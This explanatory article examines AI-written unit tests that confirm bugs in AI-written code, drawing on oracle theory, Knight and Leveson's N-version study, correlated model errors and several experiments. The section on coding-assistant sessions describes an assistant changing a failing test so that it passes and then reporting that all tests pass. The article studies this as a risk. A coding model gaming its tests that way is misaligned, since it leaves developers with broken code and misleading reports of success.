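# AI-written tests that confirm the bugs in AI-written code

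## What a passing test shows, and what it means for a test to confirm a bug

Software developers check their code with tests, short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the one it should give. Writing tests takes time, and developers increasingly hand the work to large language models. Often the same model also wrote the code. If that code contains a bug, the model may write a test that treats the wrong result as the expected one. Such a test passes because of the bug and fails once somebody fixes the code. Researchers have been measuring how often this happens, which helps show how far developers can rely on code because it passes AI-written tests.

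### The parts of a unit test

A unit test checks one small piece of a program on its own, usually a single function. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 105 papers, divides a unit test into two parts. The opening statements, called the test prefix, put the code into the situation being tested. The oracle checks whether the result is correct. It is usually an assertion, a line that specifies the expected result and makes the test fail if the code produces a different one.

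Take an invented online shop. Shipping is free for orders of 50 or more, and smaller orders pay a fee of 5. That rule is the specification, a statement of what the code is meant to do. A programmer, human or machine, turns it into this function in the language Python:

```python
def shipping_cost(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should use `>=` ("greater than or equal to") instead of `>` ("greater than"). As written, the code wrongly charges the fee to a customer who spends exactly 50. Every other order gets the right price, so a bug like this is easy to miss in a casual reading.

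A test of the function fits on one line:

```python
assert shipping_cost(80) == 0
```

The left side runs the function on an order of 80, and the right side gives the expected fee. Developers collect such tests in a test suite and rerun it whenever the code changes.

### Four tests of one function

To find out how a test relates to a particular bug, researchers run it on the faulty code and on a reference version that they take as correct, which here is the same function with `>=`. The test can pass or fail on each version, so there are four possible combinations of results.

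| | Passes on the reference version | Fails on the reference version |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty version** | Neutral: `shipping_cost(80) == 0` | Bug-confirming: `shipping_cost(50) == 5` |
| **Fails on the faulty version** | Bug-revealing: `shipping_cost(50) == 0` | Invalid: `shipping_cost(20) == 4` |

The neutral test passes on both versions because both ship an order of 80 for free. The invalid test fails on both because whoever wrote it misremembered the fee. The other two tests use the same input, an order of exactly 50, and differ only in the expected fee. The test that expects 0 exposes the bug by failing on the buggy version, while the test that expects 5 passes on the buggy version and fails on the correct one.

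*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) sorts tests this way and calls the ones that confirm bugs "fault-enforcing". *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) uses the same categories but calls these tests "misguided".

An order of 50 is the only input for which the two versions of the shipping function return different results, so only a test with that input can reveal or confirm the bug. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault when the faulty program behaves differently from the correct one during the test. It detects the fault only if the oracle also flags the result as wrong. The bug-confirming test triggers the fault, but its oracle accepts the wrong result.

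Zhao and colleagues give a real case from Commons Lang, a Java library. Its method `StringUtils.equals` should report whether two texts have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types of object. The faulty version used a stricter built-in comparison, which returned false when both texts were "abc" but their types differed. Given this version, a model wrote a test asserting that the two were unequal.

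Most tests that pass on faulty code do not confirm a bug. Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty Java methods, running two of the models both with and without extended reasoning. On average, about 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the repaired code, and about 6% were bug-confirming. An earlier study by Huang and colleagues counted every test that passed on faulty code as misguided, so its figures should not be read as rates of bug-confirming tests. The 6% is low partly because a bug usually affects few inputs, and most tests use other inputs. When a test does use an affected input, the expected result that the model writes determines whether the test confirms the bug.

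A developer at work has no reference version to run the test on, so they see only whether it passed on the present code. That tells them the row of the table but not the column. A passing test may be neutral or bug-confirming. A failing test may be bug-revealing or invalid, and somebody has to investigate which.

### Why coverage does not settle the matter

Teams often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests execute. The body of the shipping function has three lines. The neutral test, which uses an order of 80, runs two of them, the `if` line and `return 0`. The bug-confirming test uses an order of 50, for which the faulty code runs the remaining line, `return 5`. Both tests pass, and together they bring coverage to 100%.

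The bug-revealing test would have raised coverage by the same amount, since it runs the same code on the same input. Coverage records which code ran, regardless of the result the test expects. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that a coverage tool may count lines that ran before an assertion failed. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage can correlate moderately, sometimes strongly, with bug detection when models write their tests from correct code. It also found that coverage of faulty code does not necessarily indicate whether tests written from that code will catch its bug.

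Even a correct assertion may check only part of a specification. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the order of the copy can run every line and still pass when the function has scrambled the original.

A more demanding measure uses mutants, copies of the code with a small deliberate fault. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) gives the example of changing `size > 0` to `size > 1`. If some test passes on the original and fails on the mutant, the suite has "killed" the mutant, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. The score does depend on the assertions, since a test without a useful assertion kills few mutants. But it uses the original code as the standard of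 correctness. In the faulty shipping function, one natural mutant replaces `>` with `>=`, which makes the program correct. The bug-confirming test fails on this mutant, so the mutant counts as killed.

Now suppose a customer complains and a developer changes the sign to `>=`. An order of 50 now ships free, as it should, but the bug-confirming test fails. Charoosaei and colleagues note that the developer must then work out whether the repair broke something or the test was wrong all along, which can mean going back through recent changes to both the code and the tests. A developer who knows the shop's rule will correct the test in a minute, but one who doesn't may well put the old sign back.

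### The oracle problem

What a passing test shows depends on where its expected value comes from. A tool can get good inputs from the code. It can read the condition `order_total > 50`, see that behaviour changes around 50, and choose 49, 50 and 51. If it then runs the function, it gets 5, 5 and 0. The second output should be 0, but the tool can only learn that from the shop's rule, because code that may be wrong can't show what the correct outputs are.

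In software testing, an oracle is whatever judges if a program's behavior is correct, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is called the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) sorts oracles by what a person would cite to defend the verdict. It identifies seven bases: the present code, a specification, a separate program for the same task, an earlier version of the program, criteria that a person supplies, the model's own knowledge, and obvious signs of trouble such as a crash. An oracle based on the present code catches later changes but misses any bug already there.

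Two identical assertions can therefore provide different evidence. If a developer derives `shipping_cost(80) == 0` from the shop's rule, a pass is evidence that the function obeys the rule for an order of 80. If a tool ran the function and copied its output into the assertion, a pass shows only that the function still returns what it did before. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of language models and oracles, and just over half use methods that reach a verdict without a specification. Mughal and Bilal present their ranking of authorities as a conceptual claim, without a measured error rate to support it, and add that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-checked program.

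Testers can judge a program's output without knowing the exact answer by comparing two programs that ought to agree, or by checking a relation between two runs of the same program. For the shop, one such relation is that a larger order should never cost more to ship than a smaller one. This check would catch several possible mistakes, but the faulty function passes it.

### Generators that recorded present behaviour by design

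Automatic test writing is older than language models, and its best-known tools avoided the oracle problem. *EvoSuite* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011) presented a tool that generates unit tests for Java classes. The tool uses a genetic algorithm to keep and recombine the test suites that do best on a coverage target, then adds assertions. It has no specification, and *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) explains that the assertions reflect observed behaviour, so a person has to correct them if that behaviour is faulty. The paper reports two experiments in which 97 people tested code containing deliberate faults. The tool raised coverage by up to 300%, but its users found no more bugs than people who wrote their tests by hand.

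Randoop, another generator for Java, builds and runs random sequences of method calls. Its manual (2024) describes two kinds of output. Error-revealing tests show that the code breaks a general contract, such as the rule that every object must equal itself, so they can expose an existing bug without any information about the program's purpose. Regression tests record whatever the code returned. In one example from the manual, Randoop creates an empty set, checks whether it contains the number 100, and writes the result, "false", into an assertion. By default, Randoop treats even a crash with an error message as correct behaviour, because it cannot determine whether it called the method in a way the programmer ruled out.

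Recording present behaviour is reasonable for regression testing, which guards against accidental change. Suppose the shop rewrites its pricing code to add a second currency. Tests that record the old fees for orders of 20, 50 and 80 will fail if the rewrite changes any of them, and two of those three fees are right. The EvoSuite website advertises its assertions for this use, as a way to capture current behaviour and protect it against future defects. Problems arise when someone treats a regression test as evidence that the original behaviour was correct.

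Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the "Regression Only Trap". A test that must pass on the current version to be accepted cannot catch a bug in that version. This requirement excludes the whole bottom row of the table. Harman et al. distinguish hardening tests, which protect against future mistakes, from catching tests, which find a mistake in the current change.

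Unlike these older tools, a language model can read function names, comments and the developer's request, so it could in principle write a test that expects 0 where the code returns 5. But many tools built on such models still keep only the tests that pass.

### The usual session with a coding assistant

Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run programs in a loop until they determine that a task is complete. In February 2026, between 22% and 29% of about 128,000 active GitHub projects showed traces of these agents, according to a count by Robbes and colleagues cited in *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026). The count doesn't measure how much of the code AI wrote. In 391 Java projects that Milanese and colleagues examined themselves, 60% of the merged contributions with agent involvement changed test code.

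*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) describes the common workflow, in which a developer states a task in ordinary language and a model writes the code. The developer or the tool then asks the same model for unit tests, usually showing it the new code. The model runs the tests, revises whatever fails and reports back.

In the shop's case, the developer asks for free shipping on orders of 50 or more, and the assistant writes `>` instead of `>=`. It then writes tests for orders of 20, 50 and 80. If it takes the expected fees from its own code, all three tests pass. If it takes them from the developer's request, the test for 50 fails, and the assistant must decide whether to change the code or the test. Either change gives three passes and full coverage, but only changing the code removes the bug. A developer who reads only "all tests pass" cannot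 tell whether the bug was fixed, and tests written by the code's own author are a weak check anyway.

In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), three experienced programmers, Willison, Hashimoto and Steinberger, describe telling an agent to test its work at the end of a task. Steinberger recommends asking for the tests in the same conversation as the code. He says the tests "usually aren't great", but the model almost always finds problems while writing them. This is only one developer's experience, but it supports the habit, since writing even a poor test may lead a model to reread its code. Ronacher, another programmer in the study, uses agents for code and finds their tests lacking.

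Models differ widely in how much they test while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from late 2025 on 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The prompt recommended testing edge cases but otherwise left testing up to the model. MiniMax M2 wrote at least one new test file in 98.6% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 did so in 2.4%. In the test files of the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, lines that only print a value outnumbered assertions. A printed value comes with no expected result, so the model has to judge whether the value is right.

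## Why a check by the same author carries less weight

The advice that programmers should not be the only testers of their own code is much older than language models. A test exposes a bug only if the test's author expects something different from what the code does. Whoever wrote the code is less likely to expect something different, for several separate reasons, and addressing one may not address the others.

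### Three routes to a useless pass

A model's tests can pass on its own faulty code because the model took the expected results from that code, misread the specification the same way both times, or never tested an input that triggers the bug.

Copying from the code follows from the way language models write. They produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far, including its own output, and picks one. Suppose the shop's assistant has just written the faulty `shipping_cost` and is now writing a test, and has reached `assert shipping_cost(50) ==`. The developer's request makes 0 a likely next token, but the function a few lines up makes 5 likely too. Nothing in the procedure marks the request as correct and the function as possibly wrong. Most test files in the training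 data presumably sat beside code that passed them, which also makes the model more likely to write a test that agrees with the nearby code.

Konstantinou and colleagues use the term "error propagation" for AI-written tests that confirm the bugs in AI-written code, and they attribute it more to token-by-token generation than to poorly written prompts. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. Tests that models wrote after faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote before any code.

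Hiding the code from the test writer closes this route, but the test writer can still misread the request in the same way as the code writer. For example, the developer might have asked for "free shipping over 50" when the shop meant to include an order of exactly 50. A reader could fairly take the phrase to exclude that order, and a model that reads it that way writes `>`. A fresh session that sees only the request uses the same model, so it will probably read the phrase the same way and write a test that expects a fee of 5, which confirms the bug. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general case, in which the builder derives both the program and the tests from its interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation is wrong, the program and tests agree with each other but not with the specification.

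*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created such misreadings on purpose. The researchers inserted a false statement into the descriptions of programming tasks, left the required behaviour unchanged, and had models write both candidate programs and tests from the altered text. For example, if the false statement were that a list always arrives sorted, a useful test would supply an unsorted one. Tests with inputs that contradicted the false statement became rarer, by 10 percentage points for the smallest of three Qwen models and by 19 for the largest. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence instead had almost no effect.

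He and colleagues then kept the candidate programs the same and removed the false statement only from the prompt for the tests. With these tests, the system less often chose a wrong program when a right one was available. So the test writer's misunderstanding of the task caused part of the problem. The models in this experiment are now small or old, and a planted falsehood is cruder than an ordinary ambiguity, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants.

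A suite can also pass because it leaves out the input that would expose the bug. Whoever wrote `>` instead of `>=` probably wasn't thinking about an order of exactly 50, and so wouldn't test one either. The remaining tests, such as those for 20 and 80, are neutral, whereas copying and misreading produce tests that confirm the bug. Sion and April add that the gap matters even if the code is correct today, because a later change can break behaviour that nobody tested.

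*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) argues that test suites written by models mirror those models' error patterns. As evidence, it reports that such suites miss far more bugs in human-written code than in model-written code. This supports the idea that models think of a narrow range of cases. It fits less well with the idea that models are especially likely to miss their own bugs, though the bugs in model-written code may have been easier to catch.

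### How much a pass should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much these weaknesses cost. Let *p* be the chance that the code has a bug before anyone tests it, and *d* the chance that the tests catch the bug if there is one. If correct code always passes, the chance of a bug after a pass is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

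If 20 of 100 programs have a bug, *p* is 20%. Tests that catch 80% of bugs stop 16 of those 20. The other 4 pass, as do the 80 correct programs, so 4 of the 84 programs that pass, or 4.8%, have a bug.

| Tests | Buggy programs that pass | All programs that pass | Chance of a bug after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 80% of bugs | 4 | 84 | 4.8% |
| Catch 20% of bugs | 16 | 96 | 16.7% |
| Rewritten until they pass | 20 | 100 | 20% |

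In the last row everything passes in the end, so the pass carries no information and the estimate stays where it began.

The 20% starting figure is only an illustration. With weak tests that catch 20% of bugs, a pass would lower a starting figure of 50% to 44%, and one of 5% to 4%.

The assumption that correct code always passes matters more. Suppose the weak tests also contain enough wrong assertions to fail 20% of the correct programs. Then 16 buggy programs and 64 correct ones pass, and the chance that a passing program has a bug is still 20%. A pass is evidence of correctness only if correct code passes more often than buggy code.

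The row for rewritten tests assumes that the assistant always responds to a failing test by changing the test, never the code. If good tests first catch 16 of the 20 bugs, and the assistant repairs the code in half of those cases, all 100 programs end up passing and 12 have a bug. A program that passes then has a 12% chance of having a bug, which is worse than the 4.8% when good tests are left unchanged but better than the 20% before any testing. Which row a real session resembles depends on how the assistant responds to a failing test.

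Most of the argument about authorship concerns *d*, because *d* must be the detection rate for the bugs that this particular author makes. A test suite might catch 80% of the bugs in someone else's code but only 20% of the bugs in code by its own author, and an average over mixed faults would hide that difference.

A second test suite helps only if it catches bugs that the first one misses. Suppose 20% of programs have a bug, and the first suite catches 80% of those bugs and passes every correct program. A program that passes then has a 4.8% chance of having a bug. If a second suite also catches 80% of bugs, and its misses are independent of the first suite's, the two together miss 4% of bugs, and a program that passes both has about a 1% chance of having one. If the second suite misses exactly the same bugs as the first, the chance stays at 4.8%. Two suites by the same author, or by similar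 authors, probably fall somewhere in between.

### Knight and Leveson's twenty-seven programs

The best-known measurement of how often separate authors err on the same inputs comes from research on fault-tolerant software. In N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s, several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run side by side, and the majority decides each output. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. A test's expected value, when someone works it out from the specification, is like a second version of the program for a single input. If the test's author arrives at the same wrong answer as the program, the test will confirm the bug.

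Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same requirements document and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random cases, with a different set for each program so that the entry test would not filter out the same bugs from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of another version that had already come through several million tests.

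Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right output in more than 99% of cases. Based on each program's failure rate, two or more should have failed together by coincidence on about 127 of the million cases (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases. In two of them, eight programs failed at once.

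About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and the shared ones always involved students from both universities. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the requirements document, which earlier use had already cleared of ambiguities. Ordinary testing may also contribute by removing the unusual mistakes and leaving the common ones.

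They limited their conclusion to this one problem and rejected only the assumption that the versions fail independently. Using several versions may still be more reliable than using one, but by less than the theory predicts.

Even this modest claim started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own later study had found few identical ones. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had counted identical faults when they should have checked whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even if the faults look quite different. They added that a group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, had since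 analysed 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that they fail independently. This is one side's account, but careless students in one experiment can't easily explain the NASA result. Still, Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, later called the correlation of faults a debatable topic, though Lyu had been one of the critics.

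Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that caused shared failures. In the reply, Knight and Leveson thought this made sense, since people who construct test data probably make the same errors as people who write programs.

### Shared errors between language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile problem to coding agents. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry cases. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The main mistake was again geometric. Part of the task depends on the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through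 all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

A broader study suggests that the earlier result was not peculiar to one old problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. In about 66% of pairs, the two programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. For edge cases, like the shop's bug, the figure was 72%. Failures overlapped most between programs from the same model, and changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when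 one model had written all three.

These studies count failures on the same input, but a test confirms a bug only if it expects the same wrong answer that the code gives. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured that kind of agreement directly, on multiple-choice questions instead of code. When two of 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are no doubt more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies, so better models are not automatically more independent checkers.

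Newer models also tend to share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how hard the questions were for smaller models left the correlation almost unchanged.

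It is less clear how much it helps to use a model from another company. Kim and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues both found less overlap in errors between models from different companies. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as strongly as Google's Gemini models did with each other. The leading models shared few errors with small open models, but the small models were also much less accurate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that every model in the pool failed on the same 7.9% of a set of programming tasks, so no vote among those models could have produced a correct program for those tasks.

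### What verification standards mean by independence

Engineers who build aircraft and spacecraft have long separated checking from building. IEEE 1012, a general standard for verifying software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the software and that they form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that they decide what to examine and how, and financial independence means that the developers do not control their budget. The US National Academies described independence as the freedom to work without interference in a report on the Space Shuttle's software, and called it the most misunderstood feature of such checking.

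DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more checks when a failure could do more serious harm, and requires more of them to be done by someone other than the author of the item being checked. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, the standard does not define this independence any further, and certification authorities had to clarify it in a separate paper.

These rules govern who does the checking and who controls the checkers. They don't require checkers and builders to make statistically independent errors, which would be hard to certify. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, some of them 3,000 miles apart, yet their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. The practical case for outside checkers is more modest. NASA notes in its software handbook that problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station surfaced well into operation, despite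 the work of the agency's best engineers, and that new tools and perspectives tend to uncover more of them.

Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to coding agents. Technical independence means that the checking model must not have access to the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may be a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder must not be able to start, configure or stop the checker. In place of a separate budget, they require that the checker's goal not depend on the builder's success. An ordinary coding session, with one agent in every role, meets none of these conditions. Sion and April's trial suggests that separating the context matters more than changing the provider. A checker in a fresh context caught more planted faults than the builder's tests did, and a checker from another provider did no better.

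### What a dependent check still catches

Self-testing still has some value. If the function crashes on an ordinary order, almost any test that runs it will fail, whoever wrote the test. Regression tests still catch later changes that break what the code already gets right. And if a model writes `>` by accident rather than because it has the rule wrong, it may well write the right expected value in the test, since it won't necessarily repeat the mistake.

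In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) expected a model reviewing code to repeat the errors of its own model family, and found that whether it does depends on the bug. In one trial, Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error and a mishandled leap year, and found all five bugs in every run without a specification.

The results were different for bugs that broke rules from specialised fields. Claude never flagged the wrong kind of interpolation in a function for interest rates. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry, and Claude defended the swapped values as the official rule in all five runs. Gemini caught the swap every time, but no model in a panel of four caught a violation of a medical coding rule. The percentages mean little because Zietsman used only fifteen bugs, chose them to test the argument,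 and had the models review code rather than write tests.

The contrast is still informative because it seems to depend on whether the bug is visible in the code itself. A binary search that never ends looks wrong to anyone who knows binary search. The shop's bug is harder to spot because `order_total > 50` would be correct for a shop with a slightly different rule.

Voting among the programs of Ron and colleagues had similarly mixed results. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, a real benefit even though the programs were far from independent. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 to 419. In those groups, at least two programs failed on the same inputs, so the wrong answer won the vote.

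The Bayes calculation can account for this difference between bugs. Suppose that 10 of the 20 faulty programs in the example contain slips and 10 contain misreadings, and that the author's tests catch 8 of the slips and none of the misreadings. A pass then leaves a 13% chance of a bug, down from 20%. But 10 of the 12 remaining bugs are misreadings, and more tests by the same author could still miss all of them.

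## Experiments that give models faulty code to test

A model's tests can agree with a bug because the model took the expected results from the code. Researchers can isolate this cause by showing the model either a faulty or a correct version of the same code and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Few have done so, and most evaluations of AI-written tests start from correct code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* traces this habit to older generators such as EvoSuite, whose users mostly wanted regression tests. Of the earlier evaluations it reviews, it lists only one, from 2024, that showed models faulty code.

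### Judging an assertion

Konstantinou and colleagues first posted *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* in 2024 and have revised it since. In their main experiment, the models judged assertions instead of writing tests. The researchers gave each model a Java method from one of 24 open-source projects, the opening statements of a test, and an assertion, and asked for a one-word answer on whether the assertion was correct. They then planted a small mistake in the method and asked about correct assertions again.

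All four models did worse at judging assertions beside faulty code than beside correct code. A model that judged an assertion by the purpose of the method would do equally well in both cases. When the prompt included the whole class around the method, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of the correct assertions beside correct code and 39% beside faulty code. GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% to 47%, and Codestral, a model specialised in code, fell from 81% to 72%. The researchers later added GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers. It accepted 92% beside correct code, much more than the others, but had the largest drop, to 65%.

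The models' explanations also suggest that they relied on the code to decide what was correct. In one case, the correct assertion expected the largest value a Java integer can hold, but the model rejected it because the method was "expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. Neither warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy nor asking it to summarise the method first made much difference.

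The models were much better at rejecting wrong assertions, which they did at least 77% of the time when the assertions were shown with faulty code. They might still have accepted assertions that confirm the bug, because the wrong assertions came from models' failed attempts to write assertions for correct code, and probably few of them matched the particular mistake in the faulty version. The general-purpose models also tended to reject assertions of any kind.

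The models were more accurate when the tests had meaningful names. The researchers took 1,000 tests written by human developers and replaced the names, changing `shouldThrowForExistingPath` to `test0` and the variable `path` to `var0`, for example. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%, and Codestral's fell by about 4 points. The original test name practically contains the requirement that the method raise an error if the path already exists. Some tools lose this help because they use EvoSuite to write the opening of the test, with meaningless names, and use a language model only for the assertion.

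Konstantinou and colleagues also had the models write assertions, but only for correct code. Up to 77% of GPT-4o-mini's assertions passed. Since correct code does what it should, this result can't show whether a model based its assertions on the code or on its purpose. The study's conclusion that models mostly capture present behaviour therefore depends on the judging task.

### Wrong solutions in the prompt

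In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, write tests for 470 small programming tasks from three public collections. Each task had a correct solution and an incorrect one that a model had written. The prompt contained only the task description, only one of the solutions, or the description and one of the solutions.

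When the models saw the description and the correct solution, 73.9% of their tests were right, meaning that they passed on the correct solution. When the models saw the description and the wrong solution, only 47.1% were right. With the description alone, the average over the three collections was about 72%. Adding the correct code therefore barely improved accuracy, while adding the wrong code lowered it by about 25 percentage points, even though the description stated what the program should do. Huang and colleagues also examined GPT-4's errors on one collection. When GPT-4 had the description and the wrong solution, 98% of its incorrect tests had a wrong expected result, and 2% had an unsuitable input.

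The effect on bug detection was smaller. The researchers ran the tests on a separate set of wrong solutions. Tests written from the description and correct code caught 47.4% of them, and tests written from the description and wrong code caught 38.1%. Tests written from the description alone caught about 41%, so adding correct code raised the detection rate more than adding wrong code lowered it.

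Huang and colleagues also report that giving models faulty code nearly halved bug detection in real Python projects, from 13.5% to 7.1%. This evidence is weaker because it covers only 41 of the 993 tasks they tried, those for which models produced any correct tests. The two rates also count only test suites in which every test was correct. If correct tests from the other suites are included, detection falls from 35.3% to 31.0%.

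The researchers concluded that AI-written tests are better suited to protecting mature code, and that tests written early in development are more likely to treat existing errors as correct behavior.

### Real defects in Java projects

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on real bugs. They selected 318 methods affected by 233 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs from open-source Java projects that includes the code before and after each repair. They ran 11 models from six companies, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 13 model settings.

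The prompt gave the model the method and some of the surrounding code, such as the other methods of the class, and asked for unit tests. It did not describe what the method should do, so the model had to work that out from names and context. The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty and the repaired version. As a control, they repeated the experiment without the method's body, so the model saw only the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding code.

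| Method body in the prompt | Bug-confirming tests | Bug-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 138 (3.84%) | 104 (2.98%) |
| Repaired | 16 (0.46%) | 304 (8.51%) |
| None | 64 (1.62%) | 95 (2.52%) |

The figures are averages per model setting, and each setting produced between 2,500 and 4,900 tests from the faulty code. Replacing the repaired body with the faulty one made bug-confirming tests about eight times as common and cut bug-revealing tests by two thirds. About 58% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code were neutral, and most of the rest failed on both versions or didn't compile.

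The bug in `StringUtils.equals`, the method that wrongly treated equal texts of different types as unequal, shows how a model can go wrong. The types here are `String`, a text that never changes, and `StringBuilder`, a text that a program can edit. These two assertions differ only in the expected result:

```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
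```

Given the faulty code, the model wrote a test like the upper line, which confirms the bug. The test compared a `String` with a `StringBuilder`, which is the right input to expose the mistake, but its expected value was the faulty result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the code in the prompt with a written description, the model wrote a test that required the two texts to be equal, and this test revealed the bug.

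The labels depend on the repaired version being right. If a model expected sensible behaviour that the developers didn't choose, its test could be labelled bug-confirming or invalid. This probably happened occasionally across the 318 methods, but it can't easily explain an eightfold difference between two conditions that used the same methods and labels.

### The dispute over what to count

Huang and colleagues measured how far wrong code misleads a model by counting the tests that pass on that code. When models saw only the wrong solution, 34.8% of their tests passed on it, compared with 26.3% when they saw only the correct solution. Zhao and colleagues object that most tests that pass on wrong code are neutral, as about 94% were in their own data. The objection is sound, because the count depends on how rarely the bug causes a wrong result as well as how far the model was misled.

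Besides the disputed count, Huang and colleagues report how many of the same tests passed on the correct solution. Subtracting the share that passed on the faulty code from the share that passed on the correct solution gives the share of bug-revealing tests minus the share of bug-confirming ones, because neutral tests pass on both versions and cancel out.

| Solution in the prompt | Pass on the correct solution | Pass on the wrong solution | Difference |
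|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.3% | 26.3% | 36 points |
| Wrong | 47.0% | 34.8% | 12 points |

Seeing the wrong solution reduced the lead of bug-revealing tests over bug-confirming ones from 36 points to 12. This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding, but the lead alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from more bug-confirming tests and how much from fewer bug-revealing ones.

When the models saw wrong code, tests that revealed bugs still outnumbered tests that confirmed them in the small programming tasks, but bug-confirming tests were more common in the Java projects. This is probably because a wrong solution to a small task often fails on many inputs. At least 36% of the tests that models wrote from the correct solutions exposed the wrong ones, compared with 8.5% in the Java experiment.

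### Why a few per cent can matter

The 3.84% rate is low mainly because most tests give the same verdict on the faulty and repaired code. In the Java experiment, models given the faulty code wrote an average of 242 tests that gave different verdicts on the two versions. Of these, 138 (57%) passed on the faulty version and failed on the repaired one. When the prompt contained the repaired code instead, the share was 5%.

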